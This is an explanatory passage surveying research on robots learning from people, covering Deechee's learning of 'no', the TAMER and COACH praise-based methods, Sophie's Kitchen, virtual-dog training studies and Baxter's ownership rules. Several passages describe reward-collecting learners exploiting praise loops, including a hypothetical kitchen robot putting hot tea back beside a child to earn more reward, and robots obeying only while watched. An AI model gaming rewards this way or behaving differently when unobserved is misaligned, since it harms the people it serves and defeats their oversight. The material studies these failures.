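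The robot's motivation was a single number between −1 and 1. When the participant picked up a box, the robot looked up the box's preset value, which determined its motivation. Deechee "liked" a box only in the sense that this value was positive. If the motivation was positive, Deechee smiled and held out its hand, palm up. If it was negative, Deechee frowned and turned its head away, sometimes several times in a row, which some participants took for a shake of the head. If it was neutral, the robot looked back and forth between the box and the person.

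The researchers reshuffled the numbers between sessions, in the same way for every participant:

| Box | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | likes | dislikes | likes | dislikes | neutral |
| Moon | neutral | likes | dislikes | likes | dislikes |
| Square | dislikes | neutral | likes | dislikes | likes |
| Heart | likes | dislikes | neutral | likes | dislikes |
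| Circle | dislikes | likes | dislikes | neutral | likes |

Because of the reshuffling, participants could not know in advance which boxes the robot would refuse, so they would keep offering it boxes it disliked and might comment on its reaction, as the parents in Pea's study did. In *Robots That Say “No”*, Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv (2017) used this design to test Pea's account, and called it the rejection experiment. Ten people each had five sessions of about five minutes. The researchers asked them to talk to Deechee as if it were a two-year-old and told them that it had likes and dislikes, but did not mention that the study was about negation.

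The prohibition experiment tested Spitz's account with ten new participants. In the first three sessions, two or three of the boxes were forbidden and marked with colored dots on the side facing the participant. The researchers told participants to push the robot's forearm or wrist back if it reached for one of these boxes. When a sensor detected the pressure, the robot's motivation immediately dropped to a negative value and Deechee frowned. In the last two sessions no boxes were forbidden, so that the researchers could compare the robot's speech directly with its speech in the rejection experiment.

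### How the robot learned a word

Deechee could not hear anything during a session. The participant's headset recorded the speech, and between sessions the researchers transcribed it by hand and lined it up with the robot's own records. Software then picked one word from each utterance, the one the speaker had stressed most:

stress = highest pitch × highest energy × duration

The software first put each word's pitch, energy and duration on comparable scales, then multiplied them. Suppose someone says "No, you can't touch that" and, using invented numbers, "no" scores 0.9 for pitch, 0.8 for energy and 0.5 for duration, while "touch" scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The product is 0.36 for "no" and 0.25 for "touch", so the software keeps "no" and discards the rest. "No, you don't like that" would usually be reduced to "no" too, so this step removes the difference between a ban and a remark about the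 robot's feelings.

The software stored the word with the robot's state while the person was speaking. That state included what the robot was doing, which box it had in view, its motivation, and whether anything was pressing on its arm. If the state changed during the utterance, the software stored the word twice, once with each state. Deechee began with an empty memory for each participant, so it could say only words that this person had used.

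From the second session on, the robot compared its current state with the stored ones about 30 times a second to find the nearest matches. Each time a word was the best match, its score rose and the scores of the other words fell. When a word's score passed a threshold, Deechee said it. The threshold was lowest when the robot's motivation toward a box was positive, so it talked most then.

For this to work, people had to say "no" while the robot was in a negative state, because associative (Hebbian) learning links things that occur at the same time. It does not depend on whether one caused the other or whether the outcome was good.

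### What participants said to it

The robot's displays of emotion changed how people talked. In an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, participants taught the same robot in the same room, but it showed no likes or dislikes, and hardly anyone used a negative word. Compared with that experiment, negative utterances rose by 332 percent in the rejection experiment and by 391 percent, to almost five times as many, in the prohibition experiment. According to the supplement to *Robots Learning to Say 'No'* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the 2019 paper, participants in the prohibition experiment produced 4.1 to 4.7 negative utterances a minute in each session with forbidden boxes, and 2.3 to 2.6 in each session after the ban ended.

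The researchers sorted these utterances by what they were for. The table shows the most common kinds as a share of all negative utterances.

| Kind of utterance | Rejection experiment | Prohibition experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition ("No, you can't touch that") | none | 21% |
| Intent interpretation ("No, you don't like the circle") | 31% | 18% |
| Question about feelings ("You don't like the heart?") | 30% | 18% |
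| Factual denial ("No, it's not a heart") | 22% | 11% |

Prohibitions seemed like an excellent source for learning "no". Every prohibition contained a negative word, whereas some people responded to Deechee's frown without one, by asking why it was sad. A negative word was also the most stressed word in 61 percent of prohibitions, compared with 38 percent of intent interpretations (remarks about what Deechee seemed to want or feel) in the same experiment. Förster and colleagues therefore expected Deechee to use "no" better after a few sessions of prohibition.

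### Worse at saying "no"

The robot used negative words appropriately much less often in the prohibition experiment than in the rejection experiment. A coder watched the recordings and judged whether each negative word from the robot made sense in the conversation. In the last two sessions, the coder accepted 30 percent of 136 negative utterances in the prohibition experiment and 68 percent of 84 in the rejection experiment. Averaged over participants, so that talkative robots do not count for more, the figures in the 2019 paper are 33 and 74 percent. Without the participants whose robots said fewer than ten negative words, the averages are 28 and 64 percent. Neither of these differences in averages is likely to be due to chance.

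The judgments were shaky. A second coder rated about a fifth of the utterances, and the agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was only 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each coder accepted roughly half of the utterances, so they would have agreed on about 50 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.46 means that they agreed on about 73 percent. Neither coder was consistently more generous. Random disagreement of this sort would tend to obscure a difference between the experiments and is unlikely to have created one, but it makes the exact percentages unreliable.

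Much of the disagreement came from timing. Since Deechee could not hear, it answered at the right moment only by accident. People usually reply within about a second, and when a "no" came later than that, the coders could not tell whether the robot was denying that the box showed a heart or refusing to play. Nobody has measured how often toddlers use the word appropriately, so how low 30 percent is remains unclear.

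There was no gap, however, in the sessions before the last two. Counts in the supplement imply that the coder accepted 68 percent of the robot's negative utterances in the prohibition experiment and 65 percent in the rejection experiment. The researchers had good reason to compare only the last two sessions, where the conditions were the same. But the earlier figures suggest that the robot's "no" seemed more sensible while some of the boxes were forbidden, perhaps because an observer could then find a meaning for it more easily. By the fourth session, Deechee's memory also contained prohibitions from three sessions, so it had more chances to retrieve a "no" that did not fit.

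### Why prohibition taught the wrong lesson

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers compared the times when people said "no" with the readings from the pressure sensor in the robot's arm. Participants often did not push the arm. Many held the forbidden box out of reach instead.

Suppose the heart is forbidden in the first session. Deechee likes it that day, so when a woman picks it up, the robot's motivation is positive, and it smiles and reaches out. She says "No, you can't touch that" and lifts the box away. A toddler would probably be annoyed, but Deechee has no goal of getting the box, only a rule that makes it reach, so its motivation stays positive. The software stores "no" together with a smile, an outstretched hand and the heart. In the fourth session Deechee likes the heart again. When the woman offers it, the robot's state closely matches the stored one, so it smiles,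 holds out its hand and says "no".

The result depends entirely on when the push comes:

| What the person does | Motivation stored with "no" |
|---|---|
| Pushes the arm, then says "no" while still pushing | negative |
| Starts to say "no", then pushes before finishing | positive and negative, one entry each |
| Says "no", then pushes | positive |
| Says "no" and moves the box away | positive |

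Förster and colleagues report that participants did not push at all in 46 percent of cases, and pushed only after they had finished speaking in another 12 percent. They spoke while pushing, as the researchers had imagined they would, in only 18 percent. These percentages need a small correction because the timing counts in the supplement add up to 312 cases, although it lists only 265 prohibitions and general bans. The surplus seems to come from three participants' cases without a push. Without the surplus, the shares would be about 36, 14 and 21 percent, which does not change the explanation.

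The robot's recorded states show the same thing more directly. According to the supplement, its motivation during prohibitions and bans was positive 147 times, negative 133 times and neutral 29 times, excluding some readings inflated by a glitch. So a prohibitive "no" was about as likely to accompany a good mood as a bad one. When participants instead voiced the robot's feelings, its state was negative in 63 percent of cases and positive in only 6 percent. This is unsurprising, since the robot's frown prompted those remarks.

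The experiments support Pea's account more than Spitz's, at least for a learner that works by association. They do not refute Spitz, because participants may have been reluctant to touch an expensive robot and might have handled a child differently. A child can also get frustrated in more ways than Deechee could.

### Saying "no" and obeying it

If every participant had pushed before speaking, as planned, Deechee would have stored "no" with a negative motivation each time. It would presumably have used the word well, but it would still have reached for every forbidden box that it liked.

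A prohibition could affect Deechee in two ways. It added words to the robot's memory, which determined what it said, and a push briefly lowered its motivation and made it frown. Neither could change the table of likes, which determined what the robot reached for. The researchers also designed the robot so that a bad mood caused by a push, unlike one caused by a disliked box, would not make it turn away. Its arm stopped short of a box only when someone was holding it back.

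Deechee could not have worked out what was forbidden. The dots that marked the forbidden boxes faced the participant, and the researchers changed which boxes these were between sessions. The robot also could not hear "no" while it was reaching. This design was reasonable for a study of how words are learned, but the robot's disobedience doesn't show whether a better-equipped robot could learn to obey.

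Toddlers sometimes say "no" to themselves as they reach for something they are not supposed to have, which the researchers call self-prohibition. The coder put 42 of Deechee's utterances in this category and found 30 of them appropriate. Nothing in Deechee connected the word "no" to its arm movements, so these utterances differed from the committed compliance of Kochanska's toddlers, whose words went with a decision to leave the toys alone. The two can look rather similar on a recording.

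Deechee's limits came from which parts of its program experience could change, not from learning by association. The French robot arm also learned by association, but its learned link between emotion and object controlled where the arm went. If Deechee's software had linked the bad mood from a push to the box in front of it, the robot would have learned to stay away from that box.

The robot's "no" also fit poorly with Spitz's view that a child has to identify with the parent before using the parent's word. Förster and colleagues note that their robot did not need to reverse roles, because it had no concept of itself or of anyone else. Deechee stored a "no" that someone had said to stop it in the same form as one that described its own dislike. When it used the word well, it was expressing a preference that the experimenters had given it. Like the French robots, it had no way to represent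 a norm.

### Association and consequences

The researchers propose several ways to improve the robot's speech. The most ambitious is to give it goals, so that it would become frustrated whenever another agent kept it from reaching an object within a certain time. Lifting the box away would then put the robot in a negative state, just as a push does, and more of its stored examples of "no" would have the right emotion attached.

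A robot with goals could also learn from the consequences of its actions, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. An associative learner in Deechee's position records that "no" occurred during a reach, whereas a reinforcement learner records that the reach failed and becomes less likely to try again in similar circumstances. If it could hear, it might learn that reaching rarely succeeds after someone has said "no".

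Förster and colleagues describe two ways a child might come to stop at the word "no" alone. The child could learn that resisting is pointless after a parent has several times said "no" and held the child back. Or the child could infer from the parent's tone that the parent objects, and know from daily experience that parents usually get their way. Both require the child to judge whether an action is likely to achieve a goal, which association cannot do.

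Either of these would produce a robot that obeys, which Deechee never could. But the robot would obey because disobeying does not work, and that reason disappears once the person leaves. It would have learned about the person's power over it without coming to care about what the person was trying to protect.

Their third suggestion keeps the simple form of learning and relies on emotional contagion, the tendency to catch another person's mood. Saying "no" in an angry tone, perhaps with an angry face, would be enough to make the robot's motivation negative, without anyone having to push. Leonardo's built-in response to soothing speech was similar. Contagion would probably improve the timing, but on its own it would not stop the robot from reaching for the same boxes.

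Nobody has collected the data needed to tell which remedy comes closest to what children do. The researchers looked for evidence in home videos on YouTube. In some, a parent stopped a child with words alone and the child became upset, and in others the parent spoke and then quickly held the child back. A few videos cannot show which is more common. Recordings precise to a fraction of a second could help show whether children are usually frustrated before they hear the "no" or become upset because of it. If the frustration comes first, association might be enough to teach them the word, but if the "no" causes it, they must be learning in some other way.

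### Could the robot's likes become its own?

*Enactivism and Robotic Language Acquisition* (Förster, 2019), published in the journal *Philosophies*, returns to the question of where Deechee's likes came from. It compares the robot with the demands of enactivism, a school of thought that sees the mind as arising in a living being's dealings with the world. Some enactivists, among them Ezequiel Di Paolo, hold that things have value for a system only insofar as they help or threaten its efforts to keep itself going. They object to robots whose designers attach values to objects in advance.

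Förster concedes that Deechee's software assigned its likes without regard to the interaction, and even at random, and he calls that part of the program a stub. For the experiment, it mattered more that the robot showed preferences than that it had reasons for them. He also grants that Deechee was not autonomous in the enactivists' sense, because it neither repaired itself nor resisted being switched off. He points out that no physical machine he knows of meets that standard, and he doubts that people would want one that did.

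Förster disagrees with the enactivists' view that value can come only from a system's own efforts to make sense of its world. He argues that something has to get the interaction started. A robot might begin with arbitrary likes and dislikes, which could later give way to values that develop through its dealings with people. This seems right, since a robot that wanted nothing would give its teachers nothing to respond to. Babies are also born with some likes and dislikes, and they still acquire values. The weakness of Deechee's likes was that values learned from people could never replace them, because they changed only when the researchers moved to the next column of their table.

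Förster planned to add reinforcement when the robot's words achieved something (such as getting a person to close a window), when someone's tone of voice conveyed approval, or when what the robot said kept the conversation going. The recordings already contained approval. Once Deechee seemed to have mastered some words, many participants stopped naming shapes and began to say things like "well done". The software treated this as vocabulary and tried to match "well done" to something in the robot's sensor readings, which made the robot's speech worse.

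### Results on the six tests

Deechee fails the origin test because its teachers changed what it said but not what it reached for or turned away from, which the experimenters had set. The tests of absence, transfer and cost could not be applied, since the robot learned no restraint. Nor was it given the tests of others and reasons. It did not see anyone else touch a forbidden box, and nobody explained why a box was off limits, an explanation it could not have heard.

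## Training robots with praise and blame

Many of Deechee's teachers told it "well done", but its software could only treat the remark as words to learn. Other robots learn only from praise and blame. The trainer watches the robot move and presses "good" or "bad" on a remote control whenever she approves or disapproves. She does not demonstrate or describe the task, and the robot's program has no built-in goal.

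Each press sends the robot a number, such as +1 or −1. What the robot learns depends on how its program uses that number. The program can treat it as a reward to collect, a judgment of the action the robot has just taken, or a comparison between that action and the robot's usual behavior. A robot may behave the same way under all three during a lesson, but quite differently if the praise is badly planned or after it stops.

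### Praise as a reward to collect

A standard reinforcement learner treats praise like points in a video game. It chooses its actions to get the largest total over time:

total = f₁ + γ·f₂ + γ²·f₃ + …

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers the trainer sends at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. If γ is 0.9, praise that comes one step later counts 90 percent as much as praise now. If γ is 0, only the next press of the button counts.

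Suppose a woman wants a robot dog to walk four steps along a path into a house. She gives it +1 for each step toward the house and −0.5 for each step back, and the lesson ends when it goes in. If the dog walks straight in, it gets 4 points. But if it stops just short of the door, takes one step back and then one step forward, it gains −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 points and is back where it was. In a lesson of ten steps, it can do this three times before going in, for a total of 5.5 points. In a lesson of 100 steps, it can do this 48 times before going in, for a total of 28. Without a time limit, a dog that values future praise as much as immediate praise would never go in.

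Discounting helps only if it is steep. For a dog one step from the door, going in is worth 1, while walking back and forth forever is worth (−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²):

| γ | Going in | Walking back and forth | What the dog does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 | goes in |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | goes in |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 | goes in |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 | walks back and forth |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.62 | walks back and forth |

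The switch comes at a γ of about 0.82, and a dog that plans further ahead than that never arrives. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The woman could break it by scolding each step back as strongly as she praises each step forward. She could also praise the dog only for going in, but then it would get no help until it found the door by chance. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Social is special* that a trainer who wants to block every loop has to monitor every action the learner might try, which becomes impractical as tasks get more complex.

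### Praise as a judgment: TAMER

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin developed a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which avoids these loops. It assumes that a trainer has already considered the long-term effects of an action when she judges it. The robot therefore does not need to add up future praise. It learns to predict her judgment of each action and takes the one with the best prediction:

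chosen action = argmaxₐ R̂(s, a)

R̂(s, a) is the judgment the robot predicts for action a in situation s, and argmax picks the action with the highest prediction. The robot dog would predict +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it would walk straight into the house. Choosing actions this way is the same as setting γ to 0.

The drawback is that the trainer has to tell the robot what to do at every step. If a robot ignores future praise, praising it only when it arrives will not teach it to turn left at the first corner.

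In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal tested the method on Nexi, a wheeled social robot at MIT. A motion-capture system gave Nexi the distance and direction of a movable object. Every 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, the robot turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still. Knox, the only trainer, moved the object and pressed buttons to give feedback of +1 or −1. Because people take a moment to react, the software attributed each press to what the robot had been doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

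To predict a judgment, Nexi averaged the ones it had received for the same action in the most similar situations. It reduced the weight of the less similar ones, so that a single harsh judgment would not put it off an action everywhere. Knox taught it five behaviors:

| Behavior | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | drive up to the object and stop just in front of it | 27.3 |
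| Keep conversational distance | stop about two feet from the object | 9.5 |
| Look away | turn to face the opposite direction | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | stay still if the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
| Magnetic control | move as if an object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 |

The first behavior took longest partly because Knox had less practice then. Nearly all the failed sessions were caused by a mismatch between what Knox saw and what the robot registered. For example, Nexi began moving a moment after choosing an action, so praise could be credited to the wrong action. And when the object left the cameras' range, the robot kept reacting to the object's last known position, while Knox judged the robot by the object's real position. The researchers lengthened the actions and added an alarm, and Knox then taught the other four behaviors in consecutive sessions.

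Keeping a conversational distance is the only one of the five that resembles a social norm. People expect others not to stand too close and may step back or object if they do. But Nexi learned only which movements would bring a +1 at each distance from an object on the floor, and nothing in its program represented a person who might feel crowded.

### Praise as a comparison: COACH

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an online experiment suggesting that a trainer's judgement of an action depends on what the robot usually does. TAMER assumes that it does not. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green ones. Each participant saw the dog behave in one of three ways for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same permitted detour, and participants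 rated its first step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats).

| The dog's earlier behavior | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Alright: took the detour | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People who had seen the dog do worse mildly praised it for the step, while the others blamed it. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Similarly, parents praise a toddler for getting most of the soup into her mouth but wouldn't praise a ten-year-old for it.

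MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is how well things will go in the long run if the robot takes action a in situation s, and V(s) is how well they will go if it behaves as usual. The action's advantage is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the robot nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 − 0 = 5 and deserves praise. If the robot nearly always takes the best one, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 − 10 = −5 and deserves blame. Once the robot always takes the best action, that action's advantage is 10 − 10 = 0, so the trainer can stop praising it.

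Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each press to adjust the robot's tendencies directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The robot's settings, θ, determine the probability π(s, a) that it will take action a in situation s. Changing the settings in the direction ∇π(s, a) makes that action more likely. The feedback is f, and the learning rate α controls the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. The change is divided by π(s, a), so rare actions get a bigger adjustment to make up for how seldom they receive feedback. If the trainer says nothing, f is 0 and the robot's behavior does not change.

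MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback matches the advantage, the robot settles on behavior that no small change would improve. No trainer can match the advantage exactly, since she would have to see inside the robot to know its usual behavior, but she can estimate it by watching the robot.

The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small mobile robot with a camera. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers trained it by using a game controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. It learned five behaviors involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, each in less than two minutes. Three of these were following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but backing off when it was near.

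The other two were more ambitious. In one, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately to do the same with the cylinder. When both were present, the robot went back and forth between them. In the other, he taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave it a +4. The software credited a +4 to a long stretch of past behavior, so a decision made one second earlier still received nearly full credit, compared with about a fifth for a +1. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lure it.

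On the same robot, TAMER learned the first three behaviors but neither of the other two, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. The researchers set up a case in which it consistently forgot. They trained the robot to stay still near the ball by pressing "good" many times in quick succession, and then to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they praised it once for this, it drove off. Suppose TAMER had predicted a judgment of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A single +1 is lower than the predicted 5, so it could pull the prediction for staying below 3. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

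The comparison favors COACH, though it is only qualitative. The only trainer had helped design the algorithm and used teaching techniques it was built to exploit. The researchers had also written the software that picked out the two colors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* later extended COACH to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

### What people mean by "good"

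Knox and the TurtleBot's trainer knew how their robots learned, but most people would not. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) watched 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and Sophie used a standard algorithm that added up rewards. Participants could use the mouse to send any number from −1 to 1 as a reward, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it.

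All but one of the participants succeeded, but they did not use the rewards as the algorithm assumed. Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it, so they apparently meant "use this next", but the algorithm credited the praise to whatever she had just done. On average, 69.8 percent of participants' rewards were positive, and most people gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of the training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a page about the project, reports that an agent redesigned to take advantage of these habits learned faster.

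People who use praise to suggest and encourage may not intend it as a reward. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this using the loop problem. A teacher who expects the learner to collect rewards should avoid creating loops, but one who uses praise to mean "that was right" need not. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the first experiments, explains that the learners were virtual dogs because people are familiar with dogs but unlikely to assume they think in sophisticated ways.

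In the first experiment, 39 people trained dogs to follow a path into a house without walking through a garden. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (1). In 36 of the 39 cases, their responses created at least one loop. A dog could walk most of the way along the path, cut back through the garden to the start and gain 1.20 points on average. The participants had little reason to think that dogs would dislike this trade, since 35 of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

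One group of 15 participants praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as Ho and colleagues had predicted. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one away from the house, which neither theory had predicted. A dog could then earn praise by walking back and forth along it. These participants may have meant to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching the rest of the task.

In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs that really learned. Some of the dogs were programmed to collect rewards. Others worked out what the trainer wanted, using Bayes' rule:

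P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) × P(f₁ | target) × P(f₂ | target) × …

The target is the behavior the trainer might have in mind, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the dog considers "go to the house" and "stay on the path" equally likely targets. It takes a step along the path, away from the house, and the trainer scolds it. If a trainer would scold that step 90 percent of the time under the first target but only 10 percent under the second, the dog's confidence in "go to the house" rises from 50 to 90 percent.

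People successfully taught these dogs the whole task. The reward-collecting dogs learned to stay on the path but generally failed to go into the house. They exploited the praise that human trainers kept giving for intermediate steps, even as the dogs walked in circles. A simulated trainer did teach them the task by giving a large reward for arriving and punishing wrong steps. Two further experiments with 180 people each had similar results. One used dogs that never moved at random, and the other used learners that looked like preschool children.

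These experiments show quite firmly that ordinary praise is a poor reward for a machine that adds it up. The claim that people intend praise as communication is less secure, because someone could mean to provide an incentive and be bad at designing one. After a preprogrammed dog had performed perfectly for seven days, 41 other participants had reduced their praise so much that the total for the long loop was no longer clearly positive, though they still gave some praise for each correct step. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence about intention in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. They found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one. That expectation would make little sense if punishment worked only by hurting.

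### How teachers and robots adapt to each other

Sophie's trainers changed their methods as they learned how she responded. Many tried the messages about particular objects, saw that they had no special effect and stopped using them. The trainers also gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the training. They told interviewers they had noticed that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie did not react immediately. She updated her program after every action, but the trainers saw her improve in sudden jumps, usually when she restarted after a failure.

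Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a four-level scale for describing such mismatches: the robot does not learn from the interaction, learns once after it ends, learns at intervals during it, or learns continuously. They place each system on the scale twice, once for when the robot actually learns and once for when it appears to the teacher to learn. Sophie learned continuously but appeared to learn at intervals.

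They applied the scale to 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of these studies, the robot was not learning at all, but its scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness were enough to make people think it was, so they exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing. The participants who trained the preprogrammed dogs made the same mistake. In one of those experiments, all 37 rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, although it would have improved whatever they did.

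Dallas and colleagues describe their review as preliminary. They took its 20 studies from the reference list of one earlier publication, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. The problem still complicates teaching by praise, because a trainer judges what the robot has learned from how it behaves, and uses that judgment to decide when to praise, scold or stop. If the robot looks attentive, the trainer may stop too early.

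### When the praise stops

*Social is special* discusses a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get his praise, she has no reason to continue when he is away. But she might take the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, keep doing it, and discover that it wins her friends. Or she might come to find sharing rewarding in itself. In all three cases, she would share her toys while her father was watching.

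Suppose a woman praises two kitchen robots whenever they move a hot cup of tea away from a child. Both move the cup, but one does it to get praise, while the other treats praise as information about what she wants. If she leaves while the first robot is still learning, it will gradually stop moving the cup, just as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner stopped visiting the green square. This can happen even if she stays, because people often stop praising a learner once it gets something right.

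The first robot also has a reason to put the tea back next to the child. If it gets −0.5 for this and +1 for moving the cup away again, it gains 0.5 each time, as the robot dog did at the door. The second robot gains nothing by putting the tea back, since it already knows what the woman wants. It might also infer more than she told it. Ho and colleagues give the example of a mother who punishes her toddler for climbing onto a chair next to the kitchen counter, where there is a butcher's knife. If the toddler asks himself why she objected, he can work out that he should not climb onto the counter or play with the knife either.

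The two robots may behave the same way in training, because both do what the woman praises. The absence test would distinguish them if both kept learning, and so would a chance to create the problem they had been praised for solving.

TAMER and COACH fall between these two robots. They avoid the loops because they do not add up future praise, but they do not infer what the trainer is trying to achieve. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's other learner also predicted its caregiver's rewards, but it added up its predictions, which made it vulnerable to loops.

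Treating praise as information does not by itself give a robot values. The dogs that worked out their trainer's target then pursued it because their designers had programmed them to do what the trainer wanted. They would have pursued a cruel target as readily as a kind one. Such a learner also discovers one person's preference rather than a norm. But a robot that knows what its teacher was trying to achieve can act on that knowledge after she leaves.

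### Results on the six tests

Nexi and the TurtleBot pass the origin test, because feedback determined whether each robot approached an object or moved away. They pass the absence test only weakly. Nexi kept its behaviors when Knox switched off its learning, but this proves little because they could no longer change. The TurtleBot's learning algorithm, COACH, leaves behavior unchanged when feedback stops, even with learning on, but the robot could not tell whether anyone was watching and had nothing to gain by misbehaving.

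Both robots handled new positions of familiar objects, and the TurtleBot combined two lessons when it saw the ball and cylinder together. Nobody tried them with new objects, so they never really faced the transfer test. They also didn't face the tests of cost and of others. Both fail the test of reasons, because only another button press could change what they had learned.

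## A robot that learned not to throw away other people's things

When a trainer presses "bad", the robot receives one number and has to infer what was bad. Words can also give a reason. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a robot at Yale University that could use such reasons. The robot, a two-armed Baxter that works at a table, learned which objects it was allowed to pick up, collect or throw away.

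In one demonstration, Zhi-Xuan Tan asked Baxter to clear colored blocks off the table. When the robot tried to throw away a red block, Tan said "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter's software took three things from this sentence: Tan's claim to own the block, a ban on throwing it away, and a general rule against throwing away Tan's things. Deechee's software would have kept only the most stressed word.

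People often express only one of these. "Don't throw this wallet away" is a ban on a single act, "Don't touch dirty things" is a rule, and "This is my desk" is a claim. The robot has to infer the rest from what it already knows, and most of the system exists to do this.

### Rules, permissions and owners

The program stores rules, permissions and owners separately. A rule names an action and the condition under which the robot must not do it, for example:

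forbid trash if ownedBy any

This means Baxter must not throw away anything that belongs to anyone it knows about. Rules can only forbid actions, and the robot may do anything that no rule forbids. The conditions in the rules come from a short list that the researchers supplied, which includes an object's owner, its color and the area it is in.

Each permission applies to a single object and can be an exception to a rule. For example, a robot might be allowed to handle all of Blake's possessions except one favorite pencil.

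For each object, the robot also stores the probability that each person owns it. These probabilities can add up to more than 1, because people can own things together. If Alexis and Blake both say that a lamp is theirs, the robot records them as joint owners.

How firmly a rule applies depends on these probabilities. If Baxter is 75 percent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and knows of no one else who might own it, the rule against throwing it away has a strength of 0.75. The user sets how strong a rule must be for the robot to obey it. The robot would keep the wallet at a threshold of 0.6 and throw it away at 0.8. A cautious user would choose a low threshold, since throwing away someone's wallet is much worse than keeping an empty can.

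Malle, Bello and Scheutz objected that robots trained by reward cannot state what they have learned. Baxter can state its norms because they are stored as explicit rules, which are easier to read than a reward function. A person who finds a mistake in a rule can correct it directly.

### Learning a rule from examples

To learn a rule, the robot looks for a condition that covers the objects it must leave alone and excludes the ones it may handle. Suppose people have told it not to pick up Tan's red block, Tan's blue block or Brawer's green block, but have said it may pick up a red block that nobody owns. The table compares four rules the robot might consider.

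| Possible rule | Forbidden blocks covered | Allowed block wrongly covered? |
|---|---|---|
| forbid pickUp | 3 of 3 | yes |
| forbid pickUp if red | 1 of 3 | yes |
| forbid pickUp if ownedBy Tan | 2 of 3 | no |
| forbid pickUp if ownedBy any | 3 of 3 | no |

Only the last rule fits all four blocks. The allowed block is essential because a teacher who only said "don't" would give this kind of learner no reason to prefer a narrow rule over a ban on picking up anything.

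Baxter got its examples one at a time, not in a large, fixed collection like the ones many rule-learning programs start with, so Tan and colleagues designed the program to adjust its existing rules instead of starting again. After a new ban, the program starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds conditions until the rule covers few of the allowed examples. After a new permission, it looks for an exception that includes as few forbidden examples as possible and removes it from the rule. If the robot had a rule against picking up anything and then learned that it may pick up an unowned block, it could end up with a rule against picking up owned objects.

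People can also state a rule outright, which is faster but can be misunderstood. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it," but almost never means "Don't touch people's stuff!" The program therefore narrows a stated rule if it conflicts with earlier permissions, but does not widen it. Tan and colleagues base this on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which describe speakers as giving as much information as the listener needs and staying relevant. This is why "that's mine" taught Baxter a rule about Tan's property, not about property in general.

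### Changing the rule or the owner

Sometimes a person forbids an action that the robot expected to be allowed. Suppose Baxter has a rule against throwing away owned objects, and someone stops it from throwing away a block it had assumed was unowned. The robot can keep its rule and change its estimate of who owns the block, or keep its estimate and look for another rule that explains the ban.

To update its estimate of ownership, it uses Bayes' rule:

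P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

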